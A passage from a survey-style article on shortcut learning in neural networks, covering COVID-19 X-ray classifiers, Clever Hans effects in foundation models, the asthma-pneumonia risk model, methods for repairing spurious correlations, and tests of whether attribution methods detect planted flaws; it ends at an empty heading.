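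Automated clustering of the heat maps revealed a different flaw in the neural network, which treated filled-in borders as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers' software had filled in the borders of the others, and for aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output. The spurious correlation came from preparing the images for training, so a search through the original photographs would not have revealed it.

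### COVID-19 radiographs

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) that many of these groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicts the disease perfectly in the training data.

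To study the consequences, they trained networks in the same way. The positive images came from an online repository of 408 X-rays, gathered from scientific publications and websites. The negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. The networks performed well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from the region of Valencia in Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the others gave a similar result. The Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region, but the negatives were from one hospital, the positives were from several, and the two sets covered different periods.

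DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to shortcuts, did no better on outside data. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients might have had no visible signs of disease. But the drop persisted when the researchers counted only the patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19, according to a radiologist.

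They then looked for the shortcuts with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines instead of using one. Their baselines were X-rays without COVID-19. The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, which are letters that identify the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the positive and negative sources.

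A second method produced something close to counterfactual explanations. DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to redraw negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The redrawn images had clearer or cloudier lungs, and cloudiness is a genuine sign of the disease, but many also had different markers and borders. The original classifiers usually assigned the redrawn images to the opposite class. Because each image contained several changes at once, this did not show which changes affected the classification.

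To isolate the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. In the example they report in detail, the positive image's marker raised the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The negative image's marker lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63, which divides the odds by nearly 280. For comparison, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. A similar experiment with the patient's shoulders, which sit higher in the positive images, showed that the classifiers also responded to how the patient was positioned.

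The study appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021, and two accounts of the published version describe the same main findings as the preprint. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the researchers worked, reports that "accuracy" fell by half on outside data. The preprint refers instead to "predictive performance", measured by AUC. Guessing scores 0.5 on AUC, so the networks probably lost half of their advantage over guessing, not half of their AUC. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* adds that the researchers audited hundreds of models, because repeating the same training procedure gives a somewhat different model each time. DeGrave told the Allen School that doctors probably rarely or never used such models to treat patients. Several hospitals had installed at least one of them,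 COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it only for research.

### Why outside tests can miss a shortcut

Testing a model on data from another hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. Suppose that men are more likely than women to test positive for a disease at both hospitals. A network that can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray will make more accurate predictions at both by using it, and its score at the second hospital will look like evidence that it can detect the disease.

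DeGrave and colleagues found that shortcuts in their data could also work on outside data. Networks that they trained to recognise sex, or the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, also worked well on images from the other dataset. The difference in patients' positions was also present in that dataset. They inferred that only a minority of the COVID-19 classifiers' performance came from genuine signs of disease, because half of it had disappeared on outside data and shortcuts that work on both datasets could account for part of the rest. They did not measure how large that part was.

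Some of these shortcuts can mislead doctors even when the inference is sound. DeGrave gave the Allen School the example of a system that recognises an elderly patient and infers that COVID-19 is more likely. A doctor expects the result to reflect signs of disease in the image. A doctor who has already considered the patient's age and treats the result as separate evidence from the lungs will count age twice.

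Collecting positives and negatives from the same hospitals removes the most obvious shortcuts. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, trained ten published model designs on 20,515 X-ray examinations from a database covering hospitals across the United Kingdom. The models performed about as well as radiologists on British patients, but they did poorly on images from a hospital in Granada, Spain, and often failed on cases that radiologists had rated as mild. Unlike the British images, the Spanish ones were already cropped, came from one type of scanner and all had the same direction of view, so the poor results in Granada do not prove that the models relied on a shortcut. Finding the cause requires examining what the models use as well as how they score.

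### Shortcuts in foundation models

A model can learn a shortcut before anyone has chosen a task for it. Developers train a foundation model on a large, general dataset, usually without labels for any particular task. An image foundation model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and other developers train classifiers on these numbers. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues found Clever Hans behaviour in several widely used models of this kind (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025).

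An ordinary heat map explains the score for a class, but a representation has no classes. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore explained why a model represents two images as similar. If $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number in the representation of image $x$, the similarity of $x$ and $x'$ is

$$y=\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x').$$

Their method, BiLRP, applies layer-wise relevance propagation to each of these numbers in both images and combines the results:

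$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(y)=\sum_k \mathrm{LRP}\bigl(\Phi_k(x)\bigr)\otimes \mathrm{LRP}\bigl(\Phi_k(x')\bigr).$$

The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every patch score from the first image by every patch score from the second. A high total marks a pair of patches, one in each image, that together make the images similar.

They applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with their captions. They found that PubMedCLIP represented two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because both had text printed on them. These X-rays came from the online repository that DeGrave and colleagues had used for their positive images, but this time the researchers also included its negative images. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP was 88.6 per cent accurate, averaged over the two classes. It classified every image from the American hospital correctly but wrongly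 reported COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the repository's negative images. That figure is a rough estimate because the test set had only 25 such images.

Kauffmann and colleagues found related problems in general-purpose models. CLIP represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. On photographs of fish, CLIP and two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to people and hardly at all to the fish. To test whether this affected accuracy, the researchers trained classifiers on the representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They then added the logo to every truck picture and kept only the fish pictures that contained people, so that neither feature could help identify the class. The last row shows results for a network trained on labelled images in the usual way.

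| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo noticeably worsened only CLIP's performance. The evidence from the fish pictures is less clear, because the network trained with labels also lost 2.0 percentage points, and pictures with people may be harder. SimCLR lost 1.6 points more than that network, and Barlow Twins lost 5.5 points more.

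Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training methods than to the data. Text and faces help CLIP because they often reveal which caption belongs to an image. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and detecting a person in the middle of the picture is enough to do that. Collecting more images of the same kind might therefore not help.

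They also studied software that detects defects in manufactured goods without being trained on labelled defects. One simple detector compares each photograph with pictures of flawless products. Heat maps showed that it responded mostly to the real defects, but also to fine-grained noise in the background. The researchers then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such noise. Although this improved the images, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent, because its anomaly scores had depended partly on the noise.

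A flaw in a foundation model can spread to every classifier that developers build on it. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a paper by researchers including several from the Berlin institute BIFOLD, therefore calls such models "a single point of failure". BiLRP can reveal the problem before a developer has chosen a task or collected labels, but somebody still has to look at the image pairs and recognise that the text should not matter.

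### Asthma and pneumonia

In the hardest case, the correlation was real, stable and medically relevant. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States wanted to identify pneumonia patients at low risk of dying, so that doctors could treat them at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, about 11 per cent of whom had died. One method produced rules that people could read, and according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), one of these rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

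According to doctors, the likely reason was that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they were treated so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home because of their low predicted risk would have deprived them of the treatment that was keeping them alive.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They knew several ways to correct what the networks had presumably learned about asthma, but they were more worried about similar patterns they could not see, for example among pregnant women, who might also have received especially intensive care.

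Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to these data with an interpretable model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features:

$$g\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y]\bigr)=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the predicted probability of death, $g$ converts it to log odds, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. A doctor can look at a graph of each $f_j$ to see how the predicted risk changes with that feature, such as age. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression on the same data, so it was readable without losing accuracy.

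The graph for asthma showed the old pattern, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care. The AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the neural network of the 1990s had probably also learned the pattern for chest pain, but nobody noticed at the time because the readable rules did not include chest pain. An interpretable model can reveal patterns that a more complicated model may have learned from the same data, but it can also miss some of them.

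The methods that confirmed the earlier flaws would not have worked here. Doctors know on admission whether a patient has asthma, so the feature is not a leak. The pattern came from 78 hospitals, and a test at another hospital that treated asthma patients the same way would probably have confirmed it. Asthma would also look reasonable in a list of important features. To spot the flaw, a reader would have to notice that asthma lowered the predicted risk and know that it makes pneumonia more dangerous.

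Lasko and colleagues argue that the model estimated $P(\text{death}\mid x)$, the chance that a patient with features $x$ dies under the usual hospital care, but the doctors needed $P(\text{death}\mid x,\text{sent home})$, the chance that the patient dies if someone intervenes to send them home instead. Cooper and colleagues had stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They had records only of hospital patients, and they considered it unethical to send seriously ill patients home at random to get better data.

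Other researchers describe the mistake differently. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) proposes that the right target was the risk of death if all patients received equally good care. That differs from the risk at home, because a patient who would do well with ordinary hospital care might still be unsafe without any. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) treats the hospitals' treatment policy as a confounder, though strictly speaking, intensive care is a step on the path from asthma to survival, because asthma prompts the treatment.

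The same prediction can be useful for a different decision. In the talk slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the care they actually receive. The graph for asthma represents the model equally accurately in both uses, but it doesn't show which use is safe.

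The explanation about intensive care came from doctors' knowledge, and the one for chest pain remains a suspicion. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the graphs as causal, since adding or removing a feature can change the graphs for the others. They propose to repair the model by setting the contribution of asthma to zero or redrawing its graph. Lasko and colleagues regard this as a patch that corrects one visible symptom of the problem. The model still estimates the risk for patients in hospital, and every feature that influences how hospitals treat people could mislead a doctor in the same way.

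## Confirming a suspected flaw and correcting the model

An attribution can suggest a flaw but not confirm it. A highlighted corner of a horse photograph might matter because of the tag printed there or because of the grass behind it. Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, therefore call what their software finds "potential" spurious correlations. The software compares two heat maps of each image, one of the regions the classifier used and one of the regions associated with correct answers, and flags the image if they differ. It flagged roughly 35 to 40 per cent of each test set, often for the same few patterns, such as recognising a racquet by the tennis court. Dammu and Shah rely on a developer who knows the subject to confirm each pattern, and they did not measure how many would be confirmed.

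### Testing the suspicion

To test a suspicion, a developer has to name the feature precisely enough to change it ("the tag", not "the lower left corner"). The developer then changes only that feature, measures how much the model's output changes, and compares this with the effect of a control change of equal size. Cutting out the horse tag was one such change, and swapping random patches of the COVID-19 X-rays was a control.

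Heat maps suggested that ResNet-50, a widely used network, recognised cartons by a watermark in Chinese characters that many of its training images carried. Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), using ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they put a similar watermark on every test image, accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, and the average probability that the network gave to "carton" rose from under 0.1 per cent to over 7 per cent, as one would expect if it relied on the watermark. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, but that alone would not confirm the flaw, because a watermark across the middle of a picture can hide the object.

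The choice of control can affect whether a test wrongly confirms a suspected flaw. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested suspected features by comparing the effect of editing them with that of generic changes to the pixels. To check this test, Alavi also ran placebo edits that should have made no difference, such as exchanging one background for another of the same type. The test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, because any large edit shifts the output for images on which the model was unusually sure or unsure. When Alavi used placebos as the control instead, the false confirmations disappeared and the genuine ones remained. Alavi made this change after seeing the errors, so the improvement still needs a fresh test.

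Measuring the shift in the model's score is also safer than counting changed answers. Alavi trained networks on pictures with eight artificial shortcuts, where the other seven could outweigh any one of them. Counting changed answers revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring the score shift revealed all eight.

If the test confirms the suspicion, and someone who knows the subject agrees that the feature should not matter, the developer repairs the model and finally tests it on data where the correlation doesn't hold, such as horses without tags and cars with them. Researchers usually report accuracy separately for each combination of class and feature, and call the lowest figure the worst-group accuracy.

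### Deleting the feature

The simplest repair is to delete the feature and retrain the model. This loses any legitimate information in the feature, and it fails if other features carry the same illegitimate information, as the image features did in the breast cancer contest.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people with no background in machine learning could make this repair. They started from the newsgroup classifier that was right on only 57.3 per cent of web pages. Ten participants each saw LIME explanations of ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. Retraining without each participant's marked words produced ten classifiers. Five people then repeated the task on each classifier, which gave 50, and a third round gave 250.

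A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each path from the original classifier to a final one took just under 11 minutes. The participants did not know that the web pages existed, but their deletions improved average accuracy on them. Accuracy improved more with posts selected to cover the most influential words than with random posts. The paper shows the final accuracy only in a plot. With the selected posts, a path removed 200 words on average, 174 of which were each chosen by at least half of the participants.

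Every participant in this experiment, too, saw explanations, so it does not show how well people would have done without them, for example with a plain list of frequent words.

### Rebalancing the data

Developers can also collect or select data so that the feature is equally common in every class. To save compute, they can keep the trained network and refit only its last layer on a balanced subset. Somebody must label each example in the subset for both the class and the spurious feature, and the rarest combination of the two limits the subset's size. If only eight photographs show a smiling person without a watermark, a balanced subset with four combinations can have at most 32 photographs.

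When counterexamples are scarce, software can generate them. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses a generative model to alter each training image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, who would normally be a human expert, then judges whether the altered image really belongs to the new class. If only the watermark has changed, the method adds the image to the training data with its original label. This requires no labels for the spurious feature, but it takes a lot of computation and the teacher's time.

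### Penalising attributions

Deleting a pixel from every image makes little sense when it shows a watermark in one and a face in another. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead discouraged the model from using forbidden features during training. For each example $n$, a person sets $A_{nd}=1$ for every feature $d$ that should not matter and $A_{nd}=0$ for the rest. Training then minimises

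$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The second grows when a small change in a forbidden feature would change the output. The third keeps the model's parameters $\theta_i$ small, which is a common precaution. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the second and third terms.

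Ross and colleagues tested this penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. Without the penalty, the network was right on 55 per cent of test images, compared with 96 per cent for the same network on ordinary digits. Penalising the network for using the squares brought accuracy back to 96 per cent.

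The main drawback is the work of marking the forbidden features. In a simpler experiment with small coloured images, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 5 per cent of the examples to make the network switch rules, although 0.2 per cent was enough when every training step included marked examples. The strength $\lambda_1$ is also hard to set. Developers normally choose such settings by accuracy on held-out data, but here the held-out data contain the same misleading feature. Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal. If $\lambda_1$ is far too high, the network does no better than guessing.

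The penalty also acts only on gradients at the training examples, and an output can depend on a feature even where the gradient for that feature is zero. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) introduced a later version that penalises sensitivity throughout a neighbourhood of each example, and it worked when 20 per cent of the training set was marked. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found that regularisation, the wider family these penalties belong to, works less well when the shortcut is closely correlated with relevant concepts that nobody has identified.

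### Editing the internal representation

Some features, such as the colour cast of a microscope slide, have no fixed location to mark. A developer can remove them inside the network, where each image has become a list of numbers $a$. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how this works. The developer takes images of one class with and without the feature and finds the direction $v$, of length 1, in which their numbers differ. An extra layer then gives every image the same position along that direction:

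$$a'=a-v\,v^{\top}(a-z),$$

where $z$ is the average for images without the feature. If $v$ points along the first of two numbers, $a=(5,2)$ and $z=(1,3)$, the result is $(1,2)$.

This edit is quick and sometimes needs no retraining, but it requires labelled examples of the feature. It also alters every image, so it removes any relevant information that lies in the same direction. If the developer later retrains the layers before the edit, the network can encode the feature in a different direction, which undoes the repair.

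### Whether better data would be enough

If rebalancing works, a developer might do better to work on the data and skip the explanations. Delzer and Bender compared the two approaches. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and spurious feature. In this comparison, the penalty applies to the direction $v$ instead of marked pixels.

| Task and spurious feature | Uncorrected | Balanced refit | Editing | Penalty | Redrawn images |
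|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Cancer in tissue, colour cast | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

In the face and tissue datasets, the researchers had left only eight training images in each rare combination, and the methods based on explanations were clearly better. The follicle data had a natural correlation and at least 93 training images of every combination. On that data, the balanced refit came within 1.2 points of the best method, which is a negligible difference with about 150 test images. The balanced refit was also the best method on a second version of the tissue data, where the redrawn images brought no improvement.

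The figures for redrawn images are probably optimistic. Bender helped develop that method, and the teacher in these tests was a model trained on unbiased data, which a developer with this problem would not have.

Other results support the objection. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) found that repairs helped little when the spurious correlation was moderate and more when it was strong. In an experiment with sentences, Alavi rewrote the training examples in all 12 available ways without first looking for the model's shortcuts. On a test set designed to defeat shortcuts, this gave an accuracy of 64.7 per cent, while the best method that selected rewrites reached 62.8 per cent and training with no rewrites reached 59.0 per cent.

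But developers can balance data only for a feature that somebody has identified. They can find such features by using explanations, exploring the data or studying the model's mistakes. More data of the same kind would not have helped with the aeroplane borders, because the researchers' own software had added them. Rebalancing also requires labels for the feature, and explanations are less reliable for producing these. Delzer and Bender tried to label the spurious feature automatically by clustering heat maps, but the labels were usable for only five of nine dataset versions.

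### Whether repairs last

A repaired model may still fail on another shortcut. Li and colleagues named this problem after the arcade game Whac-A-Mole. They made pictures of city and country cars in which the background and a nearby object usually matched the type of car. A misleading background lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and a misleading object lowered it by 11.3. After they corrected the training for the background alone, the drop from a misleading background shrank to 4.2 points, but the drop from a misleading object grew to 26.9.

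Alavi's analysis of a simplified linear model shows that this can happen even if the model relies on the object no more than before. Suppose the car itself counts for 2, the background for 3 and the object for 2.5, and the model is right when the total is above zero. If the background helps and the object misleads, the total is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5. A repair that removes the background's influence lowers the total to −0.5, making the answer wrong, because the background no longer offsets the object. If both mislead, the same repair raises the total from −3.5 to −0.5.

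Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Correcting only the background shortcut lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, and correcting only the watermark shortcut lowered it by 5.7 points where only the background was. But worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5 per cent to 93.4 with the background corrected, 85.8 with the watermark corrected, and 98.2 with both. A partial correction can therefore be worthwhile overall and still make the model worse for some people or cases.

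These gains depended on exact edits, which were possible because Alavi had assembled the pictures from separate parts. With edits made by image-generating software, worst-group accuracy reached only 78.9 per cent. When 5 per cent of the edited pictures showed the wrong kind of bird but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy after the background repair fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent, lower than before the repair.

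In 2017, Ross and colleagues trained a series of networks on the digits with grey squares, barring each network from using the pixels its predecessors had relied on most. The second network regained normal accuracy without anyone marking the squares, but by the last round some predictions depended on that shortcut again. A similar problem affects reward models, which score answers when chatbots are trained. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which correcting a bias towards long answers reversed the bias and made the scores less accurate.

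These experiments all tested models soon after the repair, and none followed a model through years of use and retraining. They also tested only for shortcuts the researchers already knew about. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a model can pass such a test and still rely on a shortcut nobody has identified.

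## Whether attributions reveal a flaw that nobody suspects

A developer can test a model for a shortcut only after thinking of that shortcut. Attributions might help by highlighting a shortcut the developer had not considered, as they did with the tag on the horse photographs. Published successes don't show how often this works, because nobody knows how many flaws went unnoticed. Researchers have therefore planted flaws in models and checked whether explanations expose them.

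### Wolves, huskies and snow

"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, reports an early test of this kind. The test used a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

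The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right but called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky in snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME explanations for the same photographs and answered again.

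| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the test was easy. The researchers had built the classifier to fail, and snow is easy to see and name. Both of the classifier's mistakes pointed to snow, which is probably why 12 students had thought of it before they saw any explanation. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so part of the change may come from the second look.

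The same researchers simulated users who had to choose between two classifiers with almost equal held-out accuracy. One of the two did at least five percentage points worse once some artificial correlations disappeared. The simulated users picked the better classifier more often with LIME than with a simpler method. However, they were programmed to distrust every artificial feature in an explanation, whereas a real person might not recognise such a feature.

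### Several kinds of fault

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested faults in the training data, in the model's parameters and in the inputs it receives after training. For one data fault, the researchers pasted every bird in a collection of photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

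They then compared heat maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that gave all the credit to the background. They measured the match with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal map, which also accounted for how each method scored the background when there was no animal in front of it.

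Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dispute the ideal map. They trained a model on the same data and found that it was also accurate when given only the animals, so a heat map that highlights the dog might be correct. This objection weakens the exact scores more than the general finding, because the network's success on empty scenes shows that the background did influence it.

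The attributions were much less useful for the other faults. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10 per cent of the training images the wrong label. For each mislabelled image, they compared the heat map from the network trained on these labels with one from a network that had learned the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a developer would have had little chance of spotting the wrong labels.

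To imitate a fault in the parameters, researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output. Several methods, including guided backpropagation (a modified form of the gradient) and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, produced almost the same attribution maps while the upper layers were being randomized. A method that is insensitive to those layers cannot expose a fault in them.

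In the last test, the researchers gave networks inputs of a kind they had never trained on. They showed pictures of clothing to a network trained only on birds and dogs, and compared its gradient maps with those of a network trained on clothing. The similarity index was 0.70, but the rank correlation between the pixel scores was about 0.001. Two maps can therefore look alike to a person even when their rankings of the pixels by importance are almost unrelated.

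Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's answers and heat maps from one of three methods, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 when the model was sound, and 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the maps for the model that relied on backgrounds did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway.

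They rejected the models with other faults more firmly, mainly because the answers were wrong and rarely because of the maps. The researchers point out that this may be a result of the task. Many people can tell when a model gets a dog's breed wrong, but they could not judge its answers in a field they know nothing about.

### A signal the developer does not know about

The planted backgrounds filled most of each picture. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) later used a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the training data for each flawed model, one of these signals marked a single class. For example, one model estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, and in its training data the tag appeared on every image of a child before puberty. Other models classified X-rays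 of knees and photographs of dogs.

To make sure that a model really relied on a signal, they calculated a spurious score:

$$\mathrm{SC}=P\bigl[\hat y(x+c)=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\bigr].$$

Here $\hat y(x)$ is the class the model chooses for an image $x$ without the signal, $x+c$ is the same image with the signal added, and $j$ is the class that carried the signal in training. The score is the share of images that switch to class $j$ when the signal is added. The researchers called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

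They then used the similarity index to compare heat maps in three ways. The known-signal measure takes images that contain the signal and compares the spurious model's maps with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. The cause-for-concern measure takes images without the signal and compares the spurious model's maps with the normal model's. A high value is bad news, because it means that the flawed model looks healthy. The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on images that contain the signal. A high value is bad news here too, because the healthy model looks flawed. These are the results for the tag on the hand X-rays:

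| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. By that standard, all four methods highlighted a visible tag in the picture reasonably well. They also tended to highlight it when the model was normal. Some of these false alarms may reflect a real but slight response, since a tag can shift a model's output without changing its answer, and the spurious score counts only changed answers.

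Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that attributions do not reveal a signal that is missing from the image. On their own scale, the figures clearly support this only for guided backpropagation, because the other methods' maps for the two models were not very similar. But a developer would normally have no healthy model for comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that is not in the picture. The blurred background was even harder to detect, because the methods did not reliably mark it even when it was present and the researchers knew where to look.

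The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) needs example images of a concept, such as stripes. It finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates these examples from other images, then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the score for a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they were on its list of concepts, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps, but it missed the blur. When the list contained only ordinary medical concepts, its results did not differ significantly between normal and spurious models. The other method lists the training images that most influenced an answer. For spurious models, more of the listed images contained the signal, but the developer had to start from a test image that also contained it.

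Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings. An effective explanation should lower the ratings in the last two columns.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
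|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Explanations helped a little even without a warning. People who saw any of the three explanations gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for people who saw none, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. But a rating of 3 means the person was undecided, and people who saw the list of training images gave a sound model the same rating.

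### Tests with a known right answer

Zhou and colleagues found a way to guarantee that a model must be using a known feature. They took photographs of two similar species of bird, kept each label with probability $r$ and swapped it otherwise. They then altered the pictures with one of the two new labels, for instance by adding a watermark. Apart from luck, a model that ignores the alteration can have an accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. With $r=0.5$, the birds themselves are no help in predicting the label, so if a model's accuracy is above 95 per cent, almost all of it must come from the alteration.

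They trained 100 networks in this way with five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes of brightness or hue. For the 70 per cent of networks that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, nearly all the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five methods they tested achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. When the altered region covered 40 per cent of the picture, SHAP placed an average of 69 per cent of the attribution inside it, compared with the 40 per cent expected from a random map.

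SHAP was also better at finding larger watermarks, although developers most need help with features they are likely to overlook. The methods often marked a watermark's presence better than its absence. A model can learn that a picture without a watermark belongs to the other class, but the heat map then has no watermark to highlight.

Zhou and colleagues got an even clearer result with beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network was over 97 per cent accurate, which it could only achieve by using the articles. Yet the articles received just 8.6 per cent of its attention weights, hardly more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. Models that first select a few words and then classify the review from those alone did much better, and in most cases they selected the articles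 almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review were informative, these models sometimes selected irrelevant articles from the other half.

### An impossibility theorem

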